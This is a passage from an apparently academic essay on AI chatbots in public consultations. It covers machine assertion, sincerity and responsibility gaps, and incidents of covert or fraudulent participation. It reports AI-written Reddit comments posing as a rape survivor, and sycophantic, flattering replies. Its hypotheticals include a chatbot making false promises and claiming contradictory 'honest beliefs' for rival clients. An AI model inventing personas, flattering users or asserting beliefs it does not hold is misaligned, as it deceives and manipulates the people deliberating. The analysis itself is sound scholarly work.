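If the chatbot misleads the shopkeeper about the back lane and she tells her neighbours, the campaign group loses support, but the model loses nothing unless it has interests of its own. Butlin and Viebahn think having interests would probably require it to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

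Perhaps, then, the campaign group makes the assertions and the chatbot is only its proxy. Philip Nickel, who first proposed this view of machine speech, compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request is his even though she does the talking. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, but a campaign chatbot does, so this objection has less force here. They also take an objection from Butlin and Viebahn, that someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, while a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes an assertion herself about what her employer believes, and can be blamed if she gets it wrong. The chatbot is like the spokesperson in that it composes sentences nobody in the campaign group has seen, but it can't be blamed as she can.

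*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* concludes that treating chatbots as proxies cannot close the responsibility gap, and that either chatbots do not speak at all or people will have to broaden their notion of responsibility. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) usefully distinguishes sensitivity to the norms of language, which models have, from the capacity to own a commitment, which he thinks they entirely lack. He warns that mistaking the first for the second gives developers and operators a way to avoid answering for harm. A council can decide who answers for a chatbot's words before philosophers settle this, just as people hold dog owners responsible for a bite without first deciding whether it was the owner's act.

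Williams and Bayne argue that assertion comes in degrees. When a toddler who is asked about her day answers "Zoo!", she may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and no idea of her reputation for honesty, yet she is doing more than making a noise. They call this proto-assertion, and say it is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. They put chatbots in the same category, though not for all the same reasons. Chatbots switch between apparent statements, questions, warnings and fiction, defend their claims when challenged, and withdraw claims that are shown to be unsupported. The thermometer can't do any of these things. The idea of degrees suits understanding, which people plainly have more or less of, but it doesn't help much with answerability. If someone misleads the shopkeeper, she wants to know who owes her a correction, which in a toddler's case would be the parents.

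### Respect and other minds

There are two further arguments that models don't make assertions at all. Almotahari begins with how people ordinarily pass on knowledge. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, he holds that good conversation is cooperative, so speakers try to be relevant, informative, truthful and clear to serve the conversation's purpose. This takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. In a joint activity, anyone who is shown this respect owes it in return, because a person who benefits from a partner's effort and makes none is free-riding. If models had discursive respect for the people they talk to, those people would owe them the same.

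Someone who walks off while another person is mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still replying seems to owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that models have no discursive respect and so can't be cooperative speakers. He defines assertion by its power to pass on knowledge in the cooperative way, so on his account they can't assert either.

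Almotahari's argument is weakest where it moves from what people owe a model to what the model is disposed to do. He suggests that people owe a model nothing because disrespect cannot hurt it. But a disposition to get things right for a listener differs from the capacity to suffer from rudeness, and someone could hold that only the disposition matters for passing on knowledge. He answers that anything that played the role of respect would bring the obligation with it, but his opponent would deny this. Almotahari also accepts that models may have beliefs and knowledge of the world. His argument, if it succeeds, therefore counts against sincerity as Moran understands it, where the speaker gives the listener an assurance, but not against the traditional kind.

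Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, likewise takes no stand on whether models have intentions, but he argues that they can't have intentions about anybody's mind. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. Church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for it in the previous month. This correlation alone can't show whether prayer brings rain or whether long droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. Pearl concludes that a system that starts without causal assumptions and learns only from such correlations will never learn what causes what, and he includes language models among these systems.

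Tiehen then adds the premise that understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them, in which beliefs and desires cause actions. A second premise is that asserting something means intending to cause a belief in a listener by getting her to recognise that intention. On these premises, a system with no grasp of causes would have no grasp of beliefs, so it could not intend to cause one.

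The obvious objection is that models do well on tests of this ability. In research that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 matched six-year-old children at predicting where a person will look for something that has been moved without her knowledge. On questions about nested mental states, such as what one person believes that another wants a third to imagine, up to six levels deep, it got 93% right, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen replies that models may succeed by learning how words such as "belief" and "intention" go together, without representing the states themselves. This is possible, but the results date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models can probably do more that he would need to explain. His premise from Pearl is also open to doubt, because it concerns learning from passive observation. In post-training, a model produces replies and developers adjust it according to how people rate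 them, which is a little like learning from an experiment.

Even a sound version of Tiehen's argument would count less against a language model's sincerity than against its ability to assert things. A hungry two-year-old can sincerely say she is hungry without any theory of her mother's mind. Tiehen concedes that his argument may not apply if asserting something is simply expressing a belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most sceptical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have even a literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. Tiehen grants that a model's sentences have their conventional meaning, which is enough for the shopkeeper to act on a message about delivery times. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind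 to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better models alone are unlikely to end them. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, thinks that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why models seem to assert things in one sense but not in another.

### States that work like beliefs

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. On their view, a belief is roughly a state that tracks how things are and guides what its owner says and does, so whether a language model has beliefs is an empirical question.

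Williams and Bayne review the evidence up to 2024. Marks and Tegmark fed true and false statements to two Llama models and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that separated the true from the false. Pushing the activity in one direction made the models treat false statements as true, and pushing it the other way did the reverse. This matters because a pattern that merely accompanied true statements might have had no effect on what the models wrote. Other researchers have warned against reading too much into earlier experiments of this sort, but they too consider it an open question whether models have belief-like representations. Two of them, Herrmann and Levinstein, argue that a state can be more or less belief-like.

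There's less evidence about intentions. Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that correspond to tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish, and could make a model start or stop a task by manipulating them. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states play some of the role that intentions play in guiding action.

The claim that a model has no states to express therefore looks too strong, at least for beliefs about facts. The weaker claim, that it has them but doesn't speak from them, surprisingly suggests that a model can be sincere. Suppose a model has an internal state that marks "vans may use the back lane" as false, but it writes the sentence anyway because of its operator's instructions. Its words would then contradict its state, much as an insincere person's words contradict their beliefs. If a model can be insincere in this sense, it can also be sincere, when its words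 and state agree. Despite his doubts about assertion, Almotahari answers "maybe" to the question of whether models can be insincere.

This defence covers only part of what the chatbot told the shopkeeper. The chatbot might have an internal state that tracks whether its sentence about the lane is true, but that wouldn't show that it feels anything when it writes "I care what happens to your shop". In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) holds that models have no inner subjective states and write about emotions or preferences purely because of their human-like design. He doesn't argue for this view, but even if Monti is wrong, the shopkeeper has a reason to discount the chatbot's sympathy.

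### Sympathy in every reply

In a study of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, Dönmez and Falenska used automatic classifiers to count nine social signals, including trust, emotional support, admiration and the sharing of knowledge. Nearly every reply from three older models expressed trust in the person they were arguing with. The models' replies always contained at least one of the nine signals and sometimes as many as six, while about 23% of the human comments contained none and most contained only one. The odds that a model's reply offered emotional support were about six and a half times the odds for human comments that had changed somebody's mind.

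When a volunteer expresses sympathy to a shopkeeper, she learns something about how he regards her, because he might not have offered it. If a language model expresses sympathy in nearly every message, no matter who receives it, she can't learn from it how the model regards her. This is true whatever goes on inside the model.

The models were also less likely than successful human commenters to convey knowledge or a sense of similarity, the two signals most closely associated with changing a poster's mind. Readers still preferred the models' replies. Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with one human comment that had changed the poster's mind and one reply from GPT-3.5-turbo. For 83% of the posts, at least two of the three crowdworkers judging thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. Guesses about somebody else are a poor measure of persuasion,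 but the result suggests that a warm manner makes a good impression. The crowdworkers also agreed with 92 of the model's replies and only 66 of the human comments.

Dönmez and Falenska connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to match the poster's manner. When a post expressed support for someone, for instance, the model was about twice as likely as a successful human commenter to express support in its reply. "Sycophancy" is a slightly odd word for this, because it usually means confirming a person's mistaken opinion, and every one of these replies was written to dispute an opinion. If the chatbot also matches the shopkeeper's manner, she will learn more from its tone about her own message than about whoever is behind the reply.

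### Does deliberation need sincere speakers?

In Habermas's theory, sincerity is one of three grounds on which a listener can challenge a speaker, and it is meant to protect deliberation against trickery. Markovits shares much of his outlook but thinks the demand for sincerity can do harm in politics. She describes the "Billionaires for Bush", activists who stood outside a New York fundraiser in 2004, in rented top hats and fake fur, to cheer Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush. They didn't mean what they chanted, but they had a serious point about whom the president's policies favoured, and a strict norm of sincerity would have counted against them.

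Markovits's objections go beyond irony. People have several motives at once, and someone may support an environmental rule both because it is right and because a relative will profit from it. Sincerity is also awkward to challenge. A speaker can defend a factual claim by giving reasons, but can establish sincerity only through consistent behaviour or the word of third parties. Anyone who questions it risks looking hostile, and many people keep their doubts to themselves. Her most important objection is that "straight talk" is itself a rhetorical style. Listeners who accept that a speaker is being frank easily come to accept that what the speaker says is true. Language models can easily produce this style, using phrases such as "I honestly believe".

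If sincerity does so little good, a deliberation might manage without it, because people can weigh an argument without knowing whether its author is sincere. Suppose somebody argues that delivery vans will fit down the back lane because they are two metres wide and the lane is four. An engineer can check both widths with a tape measure, and anyone can see that the conclusion follows. It doesn't matter whether the argument came from a resident, a lobbyist or a model, or what the motive behind it was.

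Much of deliberation consists of testimony. When a shopkeeper writes that her older customers can't walk from the car park, a councillor who has never met them has to take her word for it. Markovits observes that citizens rarely have first-hand information about what they discuss and must use what others tell them, and she sees this as a reason to beware of people who sound sincere. Her warning is fair, but the councillor still depends on the shopkeeper's word. He needs some reason to think that she is reporting what she has seen and would answer for it if it were false. A language model has no customers and has never walked down the street. It can pass on what other people have seen, but then the councillor needs to know who they were.

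Arguments can also turn into testimony. A listener who hears dozens of claims in fifteen minutes, as people did from the fastest AI persuaders, has to take most of them on trust. The point that arguments stand on their own applies well to a written comment that an engineer can study for a week, but much less well to a live conversation with a chatbot, where the model's claims to be honest have the most influence.

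People deliberating need to be able to test a speaker's sincerity when they rely on testimony, but largely not when they have time to check the speaker's arguments. They can also test a model in a way they can't test a person. A council can give the same model the other side's instructions and ask it the same question, but it can't find out what a volunteer would have said if the other side had recruited him.

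### For the closure at noon, against it at one

Suppose the traders' association also hires a chatbot, from the firm that already supplies the campaign group, and the firm uses the same model for both. At noon the model tells the shopkeeper, "I honestly believe the street will be better without cars." At one o'clock it tells her on the traders' website, "I honestly believe the closure would be a mistake."

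Barristers argue for whichever side hires them. People don't usually consider this lying, because a court doesn't take a barrister's speeches as statements of personal belief. A barrister also may not represent both sides of the same dispute. She may not knowingly mislead the court, and can lose her career if she does.

Much of what the model writes could pass as advocacy of this kind. At noon it reports that takings rose after one city closed a street, and at one o'clock that they fell after another city did so. Both reports may be true, but each conversation gives a one-sided picture, which is a failure of truthfulness rather than of sincerity. If the model instead wrote at noon that vans may use the back lane and at one o'clock that they may not, one of those statements would be false. If the model also has a belief-like state about the lane that stays the same throughout, one of them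 would contradict that state. The model's two statements of what it honestly believes are worse still, because they can't both be sincere reports of what a single speaker thinks.

One could defend the chatbot's sincerity by counting it as two speakers, since each client's instructions create a character with its own consistent outlook, but that sincerity would be of no use to the shopkeeper. Research that Monti cites gives the two-speaker view some support. Kovač and colleagues recommend thinking of a model as a superposition of many perspectives, any of which the context can bring out, rather than as an individual with its own values. But if the client's instructions created the character who honestly believes in the closure, the shopkeeper learns from its belief only what the client wanted. Monti calls this "perspective controllability", meaning that developers and expert users decide from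 outside the conversation which values a model will express, and an ordinary user has no way to discuss those values with them.

If the instructions change only what the model writes, and not its internal record of what is true, the model resembles an advocate who privately knows better. If they change that record too, it is more like someone who talks himself into each new client's cause. An experiment like Marks and Tegmark's could investigate this by comparing the two chatbots' internal records while they discuss the lane, which nobody can do with a barrister.

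The worst of the problem has a simple remedy, whatever the experiment found. Each client could have its chatbot say which client it works for, attribute opinions to that client, and claim no beliefs or feelings of its own. The shopkeeper would lose no useful information, and she would still hear both cases, which may serve her better than hearing one.

### Affecting a discussion without taking part in it

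The last step in the argument is that a model cannot be a participant, a conclusion Monti reaches by a somewhat different route. In Habermas's scheme, each of the three claims a speaker raises depends on a different relation, whether to the natural world, to the social world people share, or to the speaker's own inner life. The shopkeeper can speak about deliveries because she unloads them, and about what is fair to traders because she is one. Monti argues that a model's text has such relations behind it only at second hand, through the writings of people who had them. He therefore holds that models give communicative performances without full communicative competence, and classes them as "linguistic machines" rather than communicative agents.

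He adds that agents can question and revise the rules they speak by, while a model can't lift a restriction that its developer has imposed. A current model can write a criticism of its instructions if asked, but this doesn't change them. Persuasion also works in only one direction. If the shopkeeper convinces the chatbot that the closure would put her out of business, it may well write that she has made a strong point, but the campaign's position won't change, and the next resident will meet the same chatbot with the same brief. A volunteer might not be able to change that position either, but he could argue with the organisers or resign.

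Monti thinks it would partly help if models could show the sources behind a statement, since this would at least treat users as people who are owed an explanation, even though it wouldn't make the exchange mutual.

Even if language models are not participants in deliberation, they can influence the people who are. People work out what they want partly in words they pick up from others. The shopkeeper's fear is about Mrs So-and-so, who has come in every Tuesday for years and can't walk far. After an hour with a chatbot, the shopkeeper may describe that fear as a concern about footfall, which is easier to answer with statistics. Monti connects such cases with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which an institution's ready-made statement of a value takes the place of a person's own, subtler reasoning. Nguyen was thinking mainly of simplified and standardised values, such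 as scores. Monti argues that models could capture values without simplifying them, because they adapt their wording to each conversation. He also argues that whoever controls the models would gain an arbitrary power over how citizens think and deliberate. He presents this as a risk and does not measure it, but it is worth measuring because so many people talk to a few models.

The conclusion that a model is not a participant is defensible if a participant is someone who has a claim to a hearing, can change her mind and must answer for what she says. It gives the council a reason not to count the chatbot's opinion as a resident's, but no reason to ignore an argument because a model produced it. It also leaves open who should answer for the model's effects. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, had earlier argued that the people who develop, use and spread such systems share this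 responsibility, and that they must disclose that an AI wrote the text and check its claims. When a developer, a supplier and two clients share a duty, each can easily leave it to the others. The council could at least require both chatbots to show the client's name at the top of every conversation. The shopkeeper's comment already carries her name, although a model chose most of the words.

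## Whose words they are

The shopkeeper's comment to the council is in English she could not have written herself, and a councillor might reasonably ask whether it is hers. Finding out who wrote the sentences won't settle that, because people can be sincere or lie in words that somebody else chose. This is true of a minister who delivers a speech that an aide drafted, a pensioner who signs a charity's form letter, and a witness who speaks through an interpreter at a hearing.

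People make words their own by endorsing them, which means adopting the text as a statement of their own view, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the shopkeeper endorses her draft, the councillor can ask whether she believes it and whether it is true, as he would with any comment.

### What it takes to adopt a text

For the words to count as hers, the shopkeeper has to read the text, understand it, agree with it and be ready to answer questions about it, not just press "send". Reading and agreeing make it likely that the words match her beliefs. Being ready to answer questions is part of the assurance that, according to Moran, every sincere speaker gives. If an official rings about the delivery times in her comment and she replies that the computer put them in, she has withdrawn that assurance.

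The council shouldn't hold her to a stricter standard than anyone else. Few ministers could derive every figure in a budget speech, and few people who sign a petition could explain its legal details. For most claims, it is enough if she can say where the claim came from and will correct it if it is wrong. But if the comment offers testimony, such as that her older customers can't walk from the car park, she also has to be able to say how she knows.

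The shopkeeper's position is harder than the minister's or the witness's. A speechwriter adds arguments, but the minister can read them. An interpreter works in a language the witness doesn't know, but is supposed to add nothing. The shopkeeper's model adds arguments in a language she can hardly read. Suppose she told it about her deliveries and one elderly customer, and the draft also states that similar closures have cut trade by a third. If she sent it, she would be vouching for a statistic she had never seen. She could first ask a nephew or a second model to translate the draft into her own language. This would reveal the statistic, but it might not show that the draft sounds angrier than she is.

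| How the comment came about | What the person named on it can answer for |
|---|---|
| A model corrects the spelling in her own text | All of it |
| A model translates her own text | Everything she wrote, provided the translation is faithful |
| A model drafts from her notes, and she reads and approves the draft in her own language | The position and the facts she supplied, and other claims if she checked them |
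| She reads and signs a campaign's ready-made letter | The position, but seldom the details |
| She types "object to the closure" and sends the draft unread | Only that she objects |
| A group that she has given general permission writes in her name | That she trusts the group |
| Somebody writes in her name without her knowledge | Nothing |

How much of the text a model wrote matters little. Writers seldom change AI drafts much, but a person may leave a draft unchanged because it says what she thinks. Even someone who sends a draft unread has told the council that she objects. The council can count her objection, but it shouldn't quote the draft's moving story about her customers as evidence.

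Being paid to submit a response doesn't rule out agreeing with it either. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) describes a consultation in which some people may have had a financial reason to respond. Even if they believed what they submitted, the money makes the number of submissions a worse guide to how many people cared. The Irish department excluded one response sent on somebody's behalf after that person asked it to. It could not identify fraudulent responses on its own because it had collected no identifying information.

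### When everybody disowns the claim

Endorsement works for a comment because a person can read it before it goes out. Nobody in the campaign group reads the chatbot's messages before the shopkeeper does. Suppose the chatbot tells her that the council will give her older customers free taxi vouchers, which the council has never offered. The campaign group says it never told the chatbot to promise this. The developer says it supplies a general-purpose model and warns everyone that the model makes mistakes. If the shopkeeper has repeated the promise in her own comment, she says she got it from the chatbot. All of them are telling the truth, but none has accepted responsibility for the claim.

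Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: people would normally hold somebody responsible, but nobody fits. The idea comes from work on machines that learn, such as self-driving cars, which may cause events that no human controlled or could have foreseen. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that speech creates a gap of its own. After a car accident, the whole community may hold a negligent driver to account. A statement or a promise creates a narrower obligation, which the speaker owes to the person she addressed. If a volunteer had invented the taxi vouchers, he would owe the shopkeeper a correction, and she could demand it in a way that a passer-by could not.

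The usual remedy is to treat the chatbot as a proxy for the person or company responsible for it. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, because the customer was dealing with Amazon. He then imagines a future Alexa that tells its owner the sun is shining when it isn't. The manual explains that the device takes a year to adapt to her, and Amazon has warned her that it will make mistakes while it learns. Amazon neither controlled nor foresaw the false statement. If the mistakes continue after that year, Amazon is liable for a defective product. But compensation for a bad product is different from what a speaker owes for a false statement, and Löhr thinks no human or company owes the latter.

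This example fits the campaign group only loosely. Alexa's owner chose to buy a device that was still learning, and it talks to her about whatever she likes. The campaign group chose the subject, the side and the audience, and the residents never agreed to put up with its chatbot's mistakes. The group could have foreseen that a chatbot told to win people over would eventually promise something false, even if it couldn't have foreseen the taxi vouchers.

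A rule can also assign responsibility that nobody had before. Löhr accepts that a new law can fill a gap, though he would add that needing the law proves the gap existed. The council could require any group that runs a chatbot in its consultation to keep transcripts, name a person residents can contact, and send corrections to everyone who received a false claim. Someone would then owe the shopkeeper a correction. She still couldn't ask that person why he had believed in the vouchers, as she could ask a volunteer, because nobody in the group ever believed in them. So treating the chatbot as the group's proxy leaves part of the gap open.

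Löhr prefers to widen the notion of responsibility so that it covers some chatbots. That would make sense of the way users complain to chatbots and chatbots apologise. But a chatbot's apology would place no burden on anyone, and operators who would rather not apologise themselves might welcome it.

### A survivor who did not exist

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments that they had read but did not stand behind. Language models wrote the comments, which numbered 1,783 according to The Decoder. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and neither its moderators nor its members knew about the experiment.

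The moderators described the experiment's design in the April 2025 post that made the affair public, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The researchers had one model guess a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, then gave these guesses to the models that wrote the replies. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again.

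Some accounts used invented personal histories in their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and wrote, "I was 15, and this was over two decades ago". Another wrote as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they had read and understood these stories, but they didn't believe them. The 15-year-old never existed, so nobody could have answered a question about what happened to him.

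One reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) objected that everybody on the forum uses a pseudonym, so only the words matter. That may be true of arguments, but the AI-generated survivor's story was testimony. Readers can't verify a real survivor's pseudonymous account either, but if he is honest, his answers to their questions will draw on what happened to him.

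MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, relays a press report that the AI comments were six times more persuasive than human ones. Particle News' *University of Zurich halts AI study after Reddit experiment sparks legal action* says the accounts earned 137 deltas, the marks that ChangeMyView users award to comments that changed their minds, or about one for every 13 comments. Whether that is six times the human rate depends on which human comments the researchers used for comparison. The moderators pointed out that the team had used several models for different parts of the work, which makes it harder to say what caused the effect. The totals also don't show how much of the effect came from the models' skill in argument and how much from the false biographies.

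The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They complained to the university and asked it to apologize publicly, conduct an internal review and advise against publication. The chair of the ethics commission replied that it had no legal power to stop publication. The university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. Retraction Watch later learned that the commission had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow.

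Reddit responded more severely, as 404 Media reports in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers eventually dropped their plan to publish. The university told Research Live that they had done so of their own accord, according to *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Swissinfo describes confusion over who was responsible. A researcher employed at the university had conceived the experiment. The ethics committee had reviewed four planned tests in April 2024, and this was the only one that involved AI bots. But this was not a responsibility gap in Löhr's sense, because people had chosen the method and reviewed each comment.

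Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, real survivors may be harmed, because readers who have heard about the experiment have a new reason to doubt them.

### Ninety thousand ticked boxes

Invented participants can also damage a consultation without persuading anybody. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on its plans to create a "smokefree generation" and reduce youth vaping. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later examined the responses, using official reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Social Care classed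 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as fraudulent submissions by bots.

Nearly all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted them, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). After the department removed them, 79.6% of the valid respondents supported the restrictions.

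The study doesn't identify the technology the senders used, though several news reports called them AI bots. The responses could have come from very simple software, since all of them consisted only of ticked boxes and all but two answered just three questions. Ticked boxes contain no arguments, so an official who read all 90,835 responses would have found no reason to change his mind about vaping, but he would have got a false idea of how many people opposed the restrictions.

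Repeated submissions to a consultation can do harm because public bodies report percentages as well as reasons, and politicians use the percentages as evidence of what the public wants. If consultations only collected reasons, repetition would do little harm, since further copies of an objection add nothing to the first.

The classification is hard to check. The department said that the fraudulent data didn't follow the route a person takes when filling in the form by hand, and that duplicates often arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. It did not disclose its exact methods and refused to release the technical data that Maani and Gilmore would have needed to verify the classification. Still, only a large error would change whether supporters outnumbered opponents. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question about disposable vapes, about 16,500 of the flagged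 responses, or 18%, would have to be genuine for opponents to draw level with supporters.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't identify who was behind the responses, but their scale and consistency made the two suspect a coordinated campaign. They compare the case with the tobacco industry's past efforts to flood consultations. In the British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But a person who returns a campaign's postcard has agreed to send it, even if she gave it little thought. A council that treated both postcards and bot responses as fraud would discard the views of real people.

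A spokesperson for the department said its controls had worked, and this time they apparently did. But the responses they caught were repetitive and badly matched to the form. A language model could write thousands of different objections, each with its own invented shop and elderly customer. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes the study's warning that consultations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk. That probably includes a city council's consultation with 4,000 comments about a shopping street.

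### The residents of Morrow County

Officials in Ohio had to decide what to do about apparently false public comments on a 94-megawatt solar farm that Open Road Renewables wanted to build in Morrow County. The company's vice president, Doug Herling, went through the comments and found at least 34 whose writers had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. WYSU (2026) reports that all 34 opposed the project, and that one writer said "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE" did not want it.

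Herling's company had an interest in discrediting opponents, but the news site Canary Media also checked the names. It searched for all 34 in an online voter database and a telephone directory and could verify only one in the town given, according to Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?*. It also found seven more suspicious comments. Such directories miss some residents, so a failed search doesn't prove that a name is false, but those gaps don't easily explain 33 failures out of 34. No evidence has emerged that a language model wrote the comments.

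In 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the concerns about fabrication but still found substantial opposition. The board relied heavily on local governments, including a township that had turned against the project by two votes to one, so it may have reached the same decision without the false comments. But after Open Road Renewables set aside duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable submissions, it found that nearly half the comments from nearby towns supported the solar farm. This makes it harder to accept the board's description of the opposition as united.

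SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) distinguishes between comments from people who don't exist and comments that real people never authorised. A real person can object when she finds out, as the one in Ireland did. If the name belongs to nobody, officials or journalists have to notice. In both cases nobody has endorsed the comment, however well it is written.

### What an AI label tells people

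One response is to require people to disclose their use of AI, and Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains several duties of this kind. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. This duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

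Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing more time to mark the output of systems already on the market.

If the city is in the EU, the campaign group's chatbot clearly falls under the first duty. Residents must learn that it is an AI, but Article 50 doesn't require it to tell them who runs it or which side it is on. The exception for published text is close to the idea of endorsement, because it depends on whether somebody has reviewed the words and takes responsibility for them. A consultation comment may not count as this kind of published text, but if it did, the shopkeeper would have a good case for the exception once she had reviewed her draft and taken responsibility for it. The provider's invisible mark doesn't depend on either step, so if it survived copying into the council's form, software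 could flag her comment in the same way as one from an invented person.

AI labels don't seem to make people much harder to persuade. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people each stated a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. They then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The conversations could weaken the belief whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had found much the same with political chatbots. A label might even help the persuader. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), which reports on research at Stanford, suggests that people may find an argument more credible from an AI than from a human they would have ignored. Given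 the earlier finding about perceived political bias, naming the campaign behind the chatbot would probably make the shopkeeper warier than an AI label would.

An AI label is still worth having, for reasons that these experiments didn't test. In them, GPT-4o argued from evidence rather than personal experience. If the Zurich team had labelled its comments as AI, the survivor's story would have lost all its force, because readers would have known that no such person was speaking. A label also lets people decide whether to talk to a machine. The members of ChangeMyView had made that decision through their rules, and the researchers overrode it.

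The shopkeeper's comment is different because a real person is behind it. If the council makes her label it, an official already dealing with a surge of AI-written complaints may take her story less seriously. None of these experiments tested how officials respond to labelled comments from residents, so we can't infer from them how large this penalty would be. But it would fall unfairly on honest people who need help with their writing, and some of them might give up the help or stay silent. A retired lawyer who writes well can do without the model or use it without saying so, and anyone who invents residents won't add a label.

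A label also doesn't show whether she checked her comment, since it applies both to the draft she had read back to her in her own language and to the one she sent unread. The council could ask whether she has read the comment in a language she understands, whether it says what she means, and whether an official may contact her about it. It could also invite her to attach what she originally told the model. Someone who invents residents can tick "yes" to every question, but is more likely to have trouble when an official phones a sample of those residents.

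Those calls also have a drawback. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who told the Guardian that barriers against bots also make it harder for real people to take part. A tenant who criticises her landlord's shop may not want to leave a telephone number. The council could let her confirm her comment at a library instead, or accept it anonymously and consider its reasons without counting it.

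## Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

Suppose the shopkeeper complains to the council that the campaign group's chatbot manipulated her. It kept telling her how well she understood the street, she warmed to it, and by the end of the conversation she had agreed to withdraw her objection. The campaign group says it never told the chatbot to flatter anyone. The developer says the people who rated the model's answers happened to prefer the ones that opened with a compliment, so the model learned to give compliments. If manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, both seem to have a complete defence.

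Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation that would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts from the usual contrast between manipulation and both coercion and rational persuasion. But plenty of influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is harmless. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, gives the panel almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on an ordinary working day, yet few people would call it manipulation.

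### Definitions written with people in mind

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't consciously aware of how somebody is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits the common feeling that manipulation is underhand. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion and honest persuasion, since a robber needs his victim to understand the threat and an honest persuader needs his listener to follow the argument.

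Some manipulation happens in full view, which is a problem for definitions that require it to be hidden. In Barnhill's draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a father who thinks his daughter should save her money tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to Brazil. She may see what he is doing, feel guilty anyway and cancel the trip. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Klenk points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. If it is the last, every unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. He also worries, on moral grounds, that if manipulation stops being manipulation once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to train the victims to be more alert, when it may be better to restrain whoever is doing it.

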